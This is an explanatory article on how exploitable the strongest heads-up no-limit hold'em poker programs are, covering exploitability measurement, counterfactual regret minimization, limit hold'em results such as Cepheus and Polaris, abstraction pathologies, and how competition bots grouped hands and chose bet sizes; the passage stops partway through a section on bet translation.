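# How exploitable are the strongest no-limit hold'em poker programs?

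## What exploitability means and how it is measured

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is the two-player form of the most widely played kind of poker. Players may bet any amount up to all of their chips. It has been a standard test problem in artificial intelligence since 2007, when the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a tournament between research programs, added a no-limit event. Each player holds cards that the other cannot see, so a sound strategy has to bluff, call some bluffs, and vary its actions at random. A program that gets these frequencies wrong may beat every opponent it meets and still lose heavily to one that knows its strategy. Its exploitability is the average amount per hand that it would lose to the best possible opponent that knows its strategy. Researchers can compute this number exactly in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. No-limit hold'em is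 far too large for an exact calculation, so researchers build an opponent to attack the program and record how much it wins. The program's true exploitability is at least that high and may be higher.

### The game and its units

A hand starts with two forced bets. The player in the dealer's seat posts the small blind, and the other player posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards. There are four rounds of betting: the pre-flop round, before any public cards appear; the flop, after three public cards; the turn, after a fourth; and the river, after a fifth. A player who faces a bet may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player who faces no bet may check or bet. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in later rounds. If nobody folds, the hand ends in a showdown, and the player who can make the best five-card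 hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The players then swap seats.

Limit hold'em allows one bet size per round and at most four bets in a round, so a player never has more than three options. In no-limit hold'em a bet can be any whole number of chips from a minimum up to the player's entire stack. The competition sets the big blind at 100 chips and resets both players' stacks to 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, before every hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that used this format and beat professional players in late 2016.

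Researchers state results in milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h), meaning thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand on average. Many papers use mbb/g ("per game") for the same unit. Poker players usually use big blinds per 100 hands, and 10 mbb/h equals 1 big blind per 100 hands.

For scale, a player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. A program with an exploitability above 750 mbb/h would therefore lose less against its worst opponent by folding every hand. Moravčík and colleagues note that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/h a sizable margin.

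*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts a game as "essentially solved" at an exploitability of 1 mbb/h, and its limit program, Cepheus, reached 0.986. The paper bases this threshold on a person who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and 1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 is roughly 0.001 big blinds, or 1 mbb. Even after a lifetime of play, the person could not reliably tell a smaller edge from luck. The threshold is higher for games with more luck, such as no-limit. The confidence interval around DeepStack's raw winnings over 44,852 hands implies a standard deviation near 24 big blinds per hand, which would put the same lifetime threshold at about 5 mbb/h.

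### Ranges, best responses and equilibrium

A decision point is a situation defined by the acting player's own two cards, the public cards, and all the betting so far. A strategy assigns a probability to every legal action at every decision point. Anyone who knows a player's strategy can work out that player's range, which is the probability of each private hand they could hold given their play so far. Before anyone acts, the 1,326 possible two-card hands are equally likely, except that hands containing a card already in view are impossible. After each action, Bayes' rule updates the range by multiplying the probability of each hand by the probability that the strategy takes that action with it, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If a player always raises with a pair of aces and raises with each weak hand a tenth of the time, then after a raise, the probability of aces relative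 to any one weak hand is ten times what it was before.

A best response is the strategy that wins the most, on average, against a fixed, known strategy. A player choosing it knows how the opponent plays each hand but not which hand the opponent holds. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one per seat, that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins what the other loses. In such games, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that a given seat has the same expected winnings in every equilibrium, called the game value, and that an equilibrium strategy secures at least that amount on average against any opponent (Schmid 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

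Exploitability is the shortfall from this guarantee. Write σ₁ for a program's strategy in seat 1, v₁ for the value of that seat, b₂(σ₁) for seat 2's best response, and u₁ for seat 1's expected winnings. Then, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it,

ε₁(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))

Subtracting a program's result from the game value matters because the seats are unequal. In limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues proved that perfect play earns the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. A program that wins 60 mbb/h as dealer against its best response is therefore still exploitable in that seat, for 27.7 to 29.7 mbb/h.

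For no-limit hold'em nobody knows v₁, which would seem to make the definition useless. Averaging over both seats removes the difficulty. The values of the two seats are equal and opposite, v₂ = −v₁, so they cancel when the two shortfalls are added, and what remains is the average of what the two best responses win:

ε(σ) = ½ [ u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) ]

Players alternate seats, so the average is the rate at which a program would lose chips over a long match. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can win chips on average.

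Exploitability measures only how a program does in the worst case. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and another that always resigns, which are equally exploitable. The measure separates poker programs more finely, because their losses are counted in chips, but a low figure still doesn't show how much a program wins from weak players.

Most programs that aim at low exploitability rely on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The algorithm plays a strategy against itself over many iterations. At each decision point, it calculates how much more each legal action would have earned than the current strategy. It weights this difference as though the player had deliberately steered the hand to that point, which is why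 the method is called counterfactual. It then adds the weighted difference to a running total, called the action's regret. On the next iteration, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that keeping these local regrets low also keeps regret low for the whole game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies from all iterations then approaches a Nash equilibrium. The standard version stores two numbers for every action at every decision point, so memory is the first limit in large games.

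### A worked example on the river

A single bet on the last round can show how a real flaw can be invisible. The pot is 1. The first player, the bettor, holds the best possible hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and may check or bet 1. The second player, the caller, holds a hand that beats only the worthless one, and calls a bet with probability c and otherwise folds. If the bettor checks, both players show their cards.

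With the best hand, the bettor earns 1 by checking. Betting earns 2 if the caller calls, which happens with probability c, and 1 if the caller folds. That averages 1 + c, so the bettor always bets the best hand. With a worthless hand, the bettor earns 0 by checking. Bluffing wins the pot of 1 if the caller folds and loses the bet of 1 if the caller calls, for an average of (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

At c = 1/2, a bluff earns nothing on average, so the bettor averages ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75, the game value, however often they bluff. If the caller calls too rarely, at c = 0.4, each bluff earns 0.2 on average, so the best response is to bluff with every worthless hand, which earns ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.80. If the caller calls too often, at c = 0.6, bluffs lose money and the best response is never to bluff, which earns ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.80. In both cases, the caller's exploitability in this seat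 is 0.05 of the pot. In general, it is half the distance between c and 1/2.

| Caller's c | Bettor never bluffs | Bluffs with half the worthless hands | Always bluffs | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

At equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands. The bettor's range after a bet is then two-thirds best hands and one-third bluffs, so a caller who risks 1 to win 2 breaks even. The caller's mistake therefore loses nothing against this bettor. The middle column stays at 0.75 for every c, so in a match of any length the faulty caller would do as well on average as a perfect one. Moravčík and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where an equilibrium player only ties with someone who nearly always plays rock.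 An equilibrium opponent does win chips from some mistakes, such as folding the best hand on the river, but not from wrong frequencies among actions that are equally good at equilibrium. Poker strategy consists largely of such frequencies.

A twentieth of a pot is large enough to matter. In a pot of 20 big blinds it is one big blind, and if a situation like this came up once every 50 hands, it alone would add 20 mbb/h.

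The example also suggests why free bet sizes make the game much harder to play soundly. In general, according to slides from a poker course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), a player facing a bet of S times the pot should call with probability 1/(1 + S), and the bettor should make S/(1 + S) bluffs for each bet with a strong hand. Both are 1/2 for a pot-sized bet. The right calling frequency falls to 1/3 for a bet of twice the pot and rises to 2/3 for a bet of half the pot. At each point in a hand, a limit program needs a response to only one bet size, while a no-limit program needs one for every size an opponent might choose, and the opponent will choose the size the program handles worst.

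### Lower bounds

Exploitability is by definition the most that any legal strategy can win on average, so the expected winnings of any particular strategy give a lower bound on it. If an opponent plays both seats equally often and its expected winnings are 300 mbb/h, the program's exploitability is at least 300 mbb/h, however crude the opponent's strategy. (If the opponent plays only one seat, the bound is its expected winnings minus that seat's game value.) *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) uses this property in local best response, its test of the competition programs. The bound equals the true exploitability only when the opponent is an exact best response. On the river, a bettor who bluffs with three-quarters of the worthless hands earns 0.775 from the caller with c = 0.4, which proves an exploitability of at least 0.025, half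 the true value.

The attacker does not need an accurate model of its target. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) points out that when a program is slow to query or reveals only its chosen actions, one can train the attacker against an imitation of it. The attack will probably be weaker, but its expected winnings against the real program are still a lower bound on that program's exploitability. A finite match gives an estimate of those winnings, with a margin of error.

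An attacker's failure to win does not show that a program is hard to exploit, because the attacker has tried only one strategy out of countless others. In the table above, the always-bluffing bettor earns 0.70 from the caller with c = 0.6, which is less than the game value, even though that caller is just as exploitable as the one with c = 0.4.

Lisý and Bowling's clearest example is a player who calls every bet regardless of cards. The best response waits for all five public cards and then goes all in whenever its chance of winning is above one half. It does so in half of all hands and wins three-quarters of those, so it gains an average of a quarter of a stack per hand, about 50 big blinds or 50,000 mbb/h. The measured winnings against this same player depend on which actions the attacker is allowed. An attacker that may only fold or call wins exactly zero. When Lisý and Bowling allowed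 their method to go all in at any stage, it won 34 big blinds per hand, because it went all in as soon as it was the favorite instead of waiting for more cards. When they kept it from betting until the turn, it won 49.

The choice of which bets an attacker considers also matters. *Approximate Exploitability* cites an experiment in a version of no-limit poker with few bet sizes, in which the attacker's result against one fixed strategy ranged from a loss of 867 mbb/h to a gain of 46, depending on this choice. The gain proves that the strategy has a flaw, though the loss alone could be mistaken for evidence of a very strong program. An upper bound on exploitability has to hold against every possible opponent, so finding one takes either an exact best response or a mathematical proof.

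### Why an exact computation is out of reach

The exact method works through the tree of everything that can happen in a hand. At each possible ending, it adds up the best responder's winnings against every hand the opponent might hold, weighting each hand by the probability that the opponent's strategy reaches that ending with it. It then works backward, summing over branches where chance or the opponent acts and choosing the most valuable action where the best responder acts. The value at the root is the best responder's expected winnings. The method visits each state only once, but Johanson and colleagues estimated that this would still take ten years for limit hold'em at three billion states per second. They then found a way to shorten the work.

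For no-limit, Johanson (2013) counted the states exactly in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*. The competition's game has 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states, so the same walk at the same speed would take about 10¹⁴⁸ years. It has 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with 3.2 × 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em. Merging hands that differ only in the labels of their suits reduces the no-limit figure to 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰, which is where the commonly quoted "over 10¹⁶⁰" comes from. Solving the game with standard CFR would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), while limit hold'em would need 523 terabytes.

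Nearly all of this size comes from the betting. The cards are the same in both games, but limit hold'em has 5,670 betting sequences that lead to a decision on the river, and the no-limit game has about 10¹⁵¹. Much of the difference adds little strategically, since a bet of 101 chips is nearly the same as one of 99 when the stacks are 20,000. Johanson also measured an earlier competition game with the same depth of 200 big blinds but only 400 chips per player. That game still has 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ decision points, so coarser chips alone would not make the exact computation feasible.

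A person can reason out the best response to a simple strategy, such as always calling. This is not feasible for a serious program, which behaves differently across an enormous number of decision points. Some programs also compute each action only when the situation arises, which takes seconds each time. Investigators can instead restrict the attacker by letting it consider only a few bet sizes, look only a little way ahead, or learn from a limited number of practice hands. The restricted attacker still plays legally, so its expected winnings are a valid lower bound on the program's exploitability, but each restriction may rule out the line of play that would have won the most.

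## Limit hold'em, 2008–2015: exploitability computed exactly

Until 2011, researchers had to restrict the attacker in limit hold'em too. They could compute a best response only inside a card abstraction, a smaller version of the game that treats groups of similar hands as one hand. Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007) tested one of their programs this way in *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*. An attacker that used the same five hand groups per round and the same reduced limit on raises as the program won 10.6 mbb/h. An attacker with ten groups per round and every legal raise won 64.8 mbb/h. Both figures are valid lower bounds on the program's exploitability, but nobody knew how much more an attacker that distinguished every hand would win. The University of Alberta's competition entry of the same year, Hyperborean 2007, used ten groups per round, and researchers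 later computed its exact exploitability as 298 mbb/h.

### The accelerated best response

Johanson and colleagues made the exact calculation feasible in 2011 by changing how it traverses the game tree. The ordinary method considers the best responder's hands one at a time and, for each, looks up how the program would play every hand it might hold. Most of these lookups are repeated, because the program can't see the responder's cards and so plays each of its own hands with the same probabilities whatever the responder holds.

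The faster method walks through the public tree, which branches only on the bets and public cards that both players see. On the way down, it carries a list of the probabilities that the program would have reached this point with each hand it could hold, up to 1,326 in all. On the way back up, it returns a list of the situation's values for each hand the responder could hold. Where the responder acts, the method picks the most valuable action separately for each hand. Where the program or chance acts, it adds the lists from the branches. The answer is the same as before, but each lookup now serves all the responder's hands at once. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

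The second speedup comes at the showdown. Once five public cards are out, each player can hold 1,081 hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. The method sorts the hands by strength and sweeps from the weakest to the strongest, keeping running totals of the probability that the program holds a weaker, equal or stronger hand. The two players can't hold the same card, so for each of the responder's hands, the method subtracts the program's hands that contain either of the responder's two cards. The hand containing both cards is subtracted twice, so the method adds it back once. The sweep runs 7.7 times faster than comparing all pairs.

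The third saving comes from treating suits as interchangeable. Before the flop, a pair of twos in hearts and spades is worth exactly as much as one in clubs and diamonds, and many sets of public cards are equivalent in the same way. If the program plays equivalent hands identically, the method can examine one case from each group of equivalent cases and weight it by the group's size, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.

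Finally, the work divides into 24,570 independent problems, because there are two seats, 7 betting sequences that lead to a flop, and 1,755 flops when those that differ only by swapping suits are counted as one. Each problem takes about four and a half minutes, so all of them take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

The result is exact apart from rounding. As a check, Johanson and colleagues computed that a player who always raises loses 3,697.69 mbb/h, which matched a figure a poker forum member had worked out in 2007. A player who always calls loses 1,163 mbb/h, compared with about 50,000 in no-limit.

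### The competition programs

Several entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition let Johanson and colleagues measure how exploitable their programs were. The table lists each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, which won the competition.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135.4 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141.4 | −1 ± 4 |
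| GGValuta | 237.3 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300.0 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318.5 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399.4 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 421.9 | −77 ± 5 |

The match results give almost no idea of how exploitable a program is, although Littlerock comes last in both columns. Rockhopper finished first with more than twice the exploitability of either Hyperborean entry. PULPO was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO but did only 6 mbb/h worse against Rockhopper. PULPO also won the competition's other limit event, which ranked programs by their total winnings against the whole field. It was not designed to approximate an equilibrium, and its strategy accepted greater exploitability in order to win more from weak opponents.

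A second round of measurements, covering four entries from 2012 and reported in Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), gave a different result. Slumbot was the least exploitable, at 90.9 mbb/h, and won both events. Hyperborean.IRO was at 106.0, ZBot at 249.4, and Littlerock at 324.2. Low exploitability and winning can therefore go together, though four volunteered programs are weak evidence for a general rule.

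### Polaris

The University of Alberta built Polaris for two public matches against professionals. It narrowly lost the first, in 2007, to Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. In 2008 it faced seven limit specialists, including Matt Hawrilenko, widely regarded by other professionals as the best human player of the game. They played six duplicate matches of 500 hands. In each, two people in separate rooms played copies of Polaris with the same cards but in opposite seats, which canceled out much of the luck. Polaris won three, lost two and tied one, becoming the first program to defeat professionals in a meaningful poker match.

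During play, Polaris switched among five strategies. One, called Pink, was an approximate equilibrium of an abstraction. The other four came from solving the game with slightly altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning a pot, which produced more aggressive play. Johanson and colleagues measured all five and found exploitabilities between 227 and 264 mbb/h, with Pink at 235. (These figures are for each strategy alone. They did not measure Polaris's rule for switching.)

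The professionals did not win anything close to such amounts. Polaris finished ahead by an average of 32.5 mbb/h across the six duplicate results that Johanson lists, with a standard error of about 34. Polaris could still have been slightly the weaker side, but if the professionals had been winning 235 mbb/h from it, the results would have clearly shown it. Johanson later used statistical methods that remove more of the luck, and concluded with 95% confidence that Polaris had earned its victory. The best human specialists had therefore lost to strategies that a best response would have beaten for more than four times the 50 mbb/h that professionals hope to win. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could win the full amount possible against a strategy without complete knowledge of it in advance.

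Surprisingly, each of the four strategies computed with deliberately wrong payoffs was slightly less exploitable in the real game than an ordinary equilibrium of an abstraction of the same size. This suggests that an abstraction's own equilibrium is not the least exploitable strategy it can express.

### Finer abstractions, worse strategies

Nearly all the competition's strong programs solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, and played that solution in the real one. As computers improved, teams solved larger abstractions, assuming that a closer model of poker would yield a less exploitable strategy. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that this assumption can be wrong.

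Waugh and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, a round of betting follows, one public card appears, and a second round of betting ends the hand. A player whose card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. In the abstractions, players knew whether they had paired the public card but not which card it was, and some could not tell certain private cards apart. Waugh and colleagues solved each abstract game and measured how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the real game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

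| First player can tell apart | Opponent in the abstract game can tell apart | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Kings from other cards | Kings from other cards | 272.2 |
| Kings from other cards | All three ranks | 274.1 |
| All three ranks | Kings from other cards | 401.3 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 359.9 |
| Everything | All three ranks | 491.0 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219.3 |

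When both players could distinguish jacks from queens, exploitability rose from 272.2 to 359.9. An abstract game can have many equilibria, some more exploitable than others, so Waugh and colleagues also searched for the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game. Its exploitability was still 357.7, so the solver's choice of equilibrium explains little of the increase.

A smaller game shows the cause, which is that a player with more options uses some of them to exploit an opponent that exists only in the abstraction. Suppose the player can choose A or B, and the opponent can choose c or d. A earns the player 8 against c and nothing against d, while B earns 5 against c and 6 against d. If the abstraction contains only B and c, its solution is B, which earns at least 5 in the real game. Adding A refines the abstraction but makes the solution worse. The abstract opponent still has only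 c, so the player switches to A to earn 8, but the real opponent responds with d and the player earns nothing.

Refinement is safe in one case, when the opponent in the abstract game has no restrictions at all. If Σ is the set of strategies that the player's abstraction allows, the solution then has exploitability

ε = v − max<sub>σ∈Σ</sub> min<sub>τ</sub> u(σ, τ)

where v is the game value and τ ranges over every strategy in the real game. A finer abstraction enlarges Σ, so the maximum can only rise and ε can only fall. The last two rows of the table show how much this matters. A player who could not tell private cards apart, but had prepared for an unrestricted opponent, was less than half as exploitable as one who saw everything and had prepared for a restricted one.

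Waugh and colleagues had seen such reversals in a toy game that could be solved exactly, and they expected them to be common in larger poker games as well. Johanson and colleagues used the accelerated best response to check this in limit hold'em and did not find them to be common. With any one method of grouping hands, larger abstractions gave steadily less exploitable strategies, though with diminishing returns. The toy game was a poor guide to how often reversals occur in the full-size game.

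### Overfitting to the abstraction

The longer CFR runs, the closer a strategy's exploitability inside the abstraction gets to zero. But in the same measurements, its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, computed exact exploitability for two abstractions with 57 million decision points each. In the first, which used ten groups per round, exploitability fell to 277 mbb/h after 45 minutes on a 48-core machine, then rose to 305. In the second, which used 9,000 groups per round, it fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289. They call this overfitting because it resembles a model improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. As in the A and B example, early iterations probably remove blunders that would lose to anybody, while later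 ones refine the strategy against an opponent that can't tell apart its own hands in the same group.

Their remedy, CFR-BR, keeps the program's abstraction but trains the program against an unrestricted opponent. Training such an opponent with CFR would have taken 140 terabytes of memory. CFR-BR instead draws a flop and a turn card at random, computes the opponent's best response for the rest of that hand, updates the program's strategy, and discards the response. It stores the opponent's strategy for only the first two rounds, which reduces the memory needed for the opponent to about one gigabyte.

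In the ten-group abstraction, exploitability fell from 305 to 92.6 mbb/h, and in the 9,000-group one from 289 to 60.7. The abstractions could represent much less exploitable strategies than CFR had been finding, so most of the weakness had come from restricting the training opponent. Even an abstraction with two groups per round produced a strategy that fits on a floppy disk and is exploitable for 218 mbb/h, less than five of the seven programs in the 2010 table.

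The CFR-BR strategies were three to five times less exploitable than ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions, but lost to them by 17 to 26 mbb/h. They also did worse than the CFR strategies against the much larger Hyperborean 2011. A team that chose its entry by playing candidates against each other would therefore have rejected the less exploitable strategies.

CFR-BR cut exploitability from about 105 to 41.2 mbb/h when applied to the abstraction behind Hyperborean 2011, and to 37 mbb/h after a longer run. A larger attempt in 2012 kept every distinction between hands until the river and used about two terabytes of memory. Johanson reports that it reached 26.6 mbb/h and was leveling off near 25, which persuaded the group that abstraction would not get them to 1 mbb/h.

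### Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues therefore solved limit hold'em without abstraction. Even when hands that differ only in their suits are merged, the game has 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, hundreds of times more than the largest version anyone had solved. Storing the solver's numbers at four bytes each would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded them to integers and compressed them about thirteen to one, which brought the total below 11 terabytes. They spread this data over the disks of 200 computers.

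They also replaced CFR with Oskari Tammelin's faster variant, CFR+. Ordinary CFR lets an action's regret fall far below zero, so an action that looked bad early may need many iterations to recover once it becomes useful. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so the program can play the action again as soon as it does better than the current strategy. Each iteration covered the whole game and took about 61 minutes. After 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the final strategy, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h, as computed by the accelerated best response.

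The earlier bounds on the dealer's advantage come from the same check. The lower bound is what Cepheus wins as dealer against a best response, and the upper bound is what a best response wins as dealer against Cepheus.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy secures the game value from the start of a hand but isn't guaranteed to play well in positions that only an earlier mistake could produce. "Essentially" refers to the lifetime-of-play threshold described above. After a lifetime of play against the opponent that best exploits it, Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead.

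To measure how much the older programs lost to nearly perfect play, Bowling and colleagues had each one play a million pairs of duplicate hands against Cepheus.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
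| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

As in the river example above, nearly perfect play failed to exploit most weaknesses. Cepheus won less than a tenth of what a best response would have won from the 2007 and 2008 programs. The clearest case is Hyperborean 2009, which lost less to Cepheus than any of its predecessors but was far more exploitable than they were. Its designers had solved a very fine abstraction in separate fragments, a technique with no guarantee on exploitability. Detecting the losses to Cepheus took an enormous number of hands, because an ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb/h, larger than any loss in the table.

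### Why it did not carry over to no-limit

Three techniques made the exact calculation possible in limit hold'em, and all of them concern the cards. The public tree lets all private hands share one pass, sorting speeds up their comparison, and suit symmetry removes duplicate deals. None of them reduces the number of betting sequences, which account for nearly all of the no-limit game's size. If the three speedups multiply, they make the calculation about 18,000 times faster, which would shorten the 10¹⁴⁸ years estimated above to roughly 10¹⁴⁴. Running the pieces in parallel would not shorten it enough to matter. Solving the no-limit game with CFR+, the method behind Cepheus, is equally hopeless because CFR+ has to visit and store every decision point.

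The method also needs to look up the program's strategy quickly at every point in the game. Bowling and colleagues could not measure PsOpti4, a limit program from 2003, because it took too long to act.

The evidence that finer abstractions usually help cannot safely be applied to no-limit programs either. It comes from card abstraction in limit programs, which have no need to leave out bet sizes. Waugh and colleagues tested betting abstraction in a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em with 12 chips per player. When both players in the abstract game could bet only all-in, the first player's exploitability was 238.0 thousandths of a chip per hand. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised it to 373.3, and also adding bets of half and twice the pot lowered it to 94.0. The builders of no-limit programs had to choose bet sizes in a vastly larger game, where they could not calculate exactly whether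 an added bet had made their program less exploitable.

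## How the no-limit competition bots were built, 2010–2016

Two universities and two independent programmers produced several of the leading no-limit programs of these years. Tuomas Sandholm and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built the Tartanian series, including Tartanian4 (2010), Tartanian7 (2014) and Baby Tartanian8 (2016). They also built Claudico, an improved version of Tartanian7 that lost a match to four professionals in 2015. The University of Alberta entered no-limit versions of Hyperborean. Eric Jackson wrote Slumbot, and Tim Reiff wrote Act1.

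According to Lisý and Bowling, the most successful no-limit bots shared one basic design. Their builders grouped similar hands, kept only a few bet sizes, and solved the resulting small game with a variant of CFR. During play, each bot translated the real situation into the small game and looked up what to do.

### Grouping hands

A hand's strength is its probability of winning at showdown. Before the river, average strength is a poor way to group hands, because hands with the same average can develop very differently. Suppose one hand is sure to end with a strength of 0.5, while another, such as a flush draw, ends at 1 half the time and at 0 otherwise. Both average 0.5, but the player with the second hand will soon know whether to bet or give up. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, therefore averaged the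 square of the final strength, which gives 0.25 for the first hand and 0.5 for the second. They ranked all hands by this number and cut the ranking into 64 equal groups on the flop, then split each group into eight on the turn and each of those into eight on the river.

A single number still leaves out much of a hand's potential. In *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen compared histograms of the situations each hand could lead to. Later programs compared histograms by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one histogram into the other. For the two hands above, all the probability moves by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. In *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2014) took every later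 round into account instead of only the last, and their program played better as a result.

Builders also let their programs forget distinctions between hands from earlier rounds. Before the flop, the best programs distinguished king-three from king-four. On a flop of king, jack and nine, the difference hardly matters, and keeping track of it would use up groups that could separate more important cases. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) reports that programs that dropped such distinctions consistently beat those that kept them all, even though the proof that CFR approaches equilibrium doesn't in general cover programs that drop them.

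Tartanian7 sorted the possible flops into 60 groups, then sorted the hands within each into 500 groups, making 30,000 groups per round. There are about 2.8 billion combinations of two private and five public cards, so the average group on the river covers more than 90,000 of them.

The program has to play every hand in a group the same way, which loses chips when the hands differ in value. Suppose the pot is 1 and the opponent bets 1 on the river. Calling risks 1 to win 2, so if a hand wins with probability w, calling earns 3w − 1 on average and folding earns 0. Suppose also that a group includes two equally likely hands, one that wins 45% of the time and one that wins 25%.

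| Hand | Earned by calling | Best action | Earned by the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 45% | 0.35 | Call | 0.35 |
| Wins 25% | −0.25 | Fold | 0 |
| Average | 0.05 | – | 0.175 |

If the program must play every hand in the group the same way, its best choice is to call, which earns 0.05 of the pot on average. A player who could tell the hands apart would earn 0.175, so grouping them loses the program an eighth of the pot.

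Hands of equal strength can differ in value. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, gives the example of a board with the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. The three and two of clubs tie with the three of spades and two of clubs as the worst possible hand. The hand with the three of spades is better for a huge bluff, because the opponent can't hold that card and so has 36 possible flushes instead of 45.

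Claudico computed a new river strategy during play, but it still grouped hands by strength, so it put worthless hands with and without a spade in the same bottom group. In one hand, it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a worthless hand that contained no spade. The team removed its largest river bets partway through the match. Dong Kim, one of the professionals, later told Ganzfried that Claudico had been making money on those bets, so its opponents had not managed to exploit the flaw.

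### Choosing bet sizes and solving the small game

The simplest set of actions, which Schnizlein and colleagues used, lets a player fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in. Brown and colleagues describe a larger set, with bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot as well as all-in. Every added size multiplies the number of betting sequences, and the program needs a strategy for every group of hands in each sequence. With a fixed amount of memory, a team can therefore include more bet sizes only by dividing the hands into fewer groups.

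Brown and Sandholm gave Baby Tartanian8's opponent more bet sizes than the program itself could use. They explain in *Baby Tartanian8* (2016) that a program can do without its own poor bets but still needs a sensible reply when an opponent makes one. The extra sizes also bring the small game closer to one with an unrestricted opponent, the condition under which Waugh and colleagues showed that refinement is safe. To choose the sizes, they solved smaller games and kept the actions that those solutions used most. No such rule is fully reliable, since *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2013) reports cases in which a program did better after bad actions were added to its menu and optimal ones removed.

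Teams solved the small game with versions of CFR that deal random cards and follow only a sample of the branches in each iteration. Tartanian7's computation took 1,200 hours on 961 processor cores. Its game had 66 billion decision points, about 1/200 as many as Cepheus handled in limit hold'em. Baby Tartanian8 used about two million core-hours. Because its menu differed for the two players, Brown and Sandholm solved two games, one for each seat, and kept half of each solution.

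### Translating bets

The small game includes only some bet sizes. The earliest programs treated any other bet as the nearest included size, a method known as hard translation. An opponent who knows the boundaries between sizes can exploit this by betting the largest amount that the program still treats as a pot-sized bet when they have a good hand, and the smallest such amount when they have a bad one.

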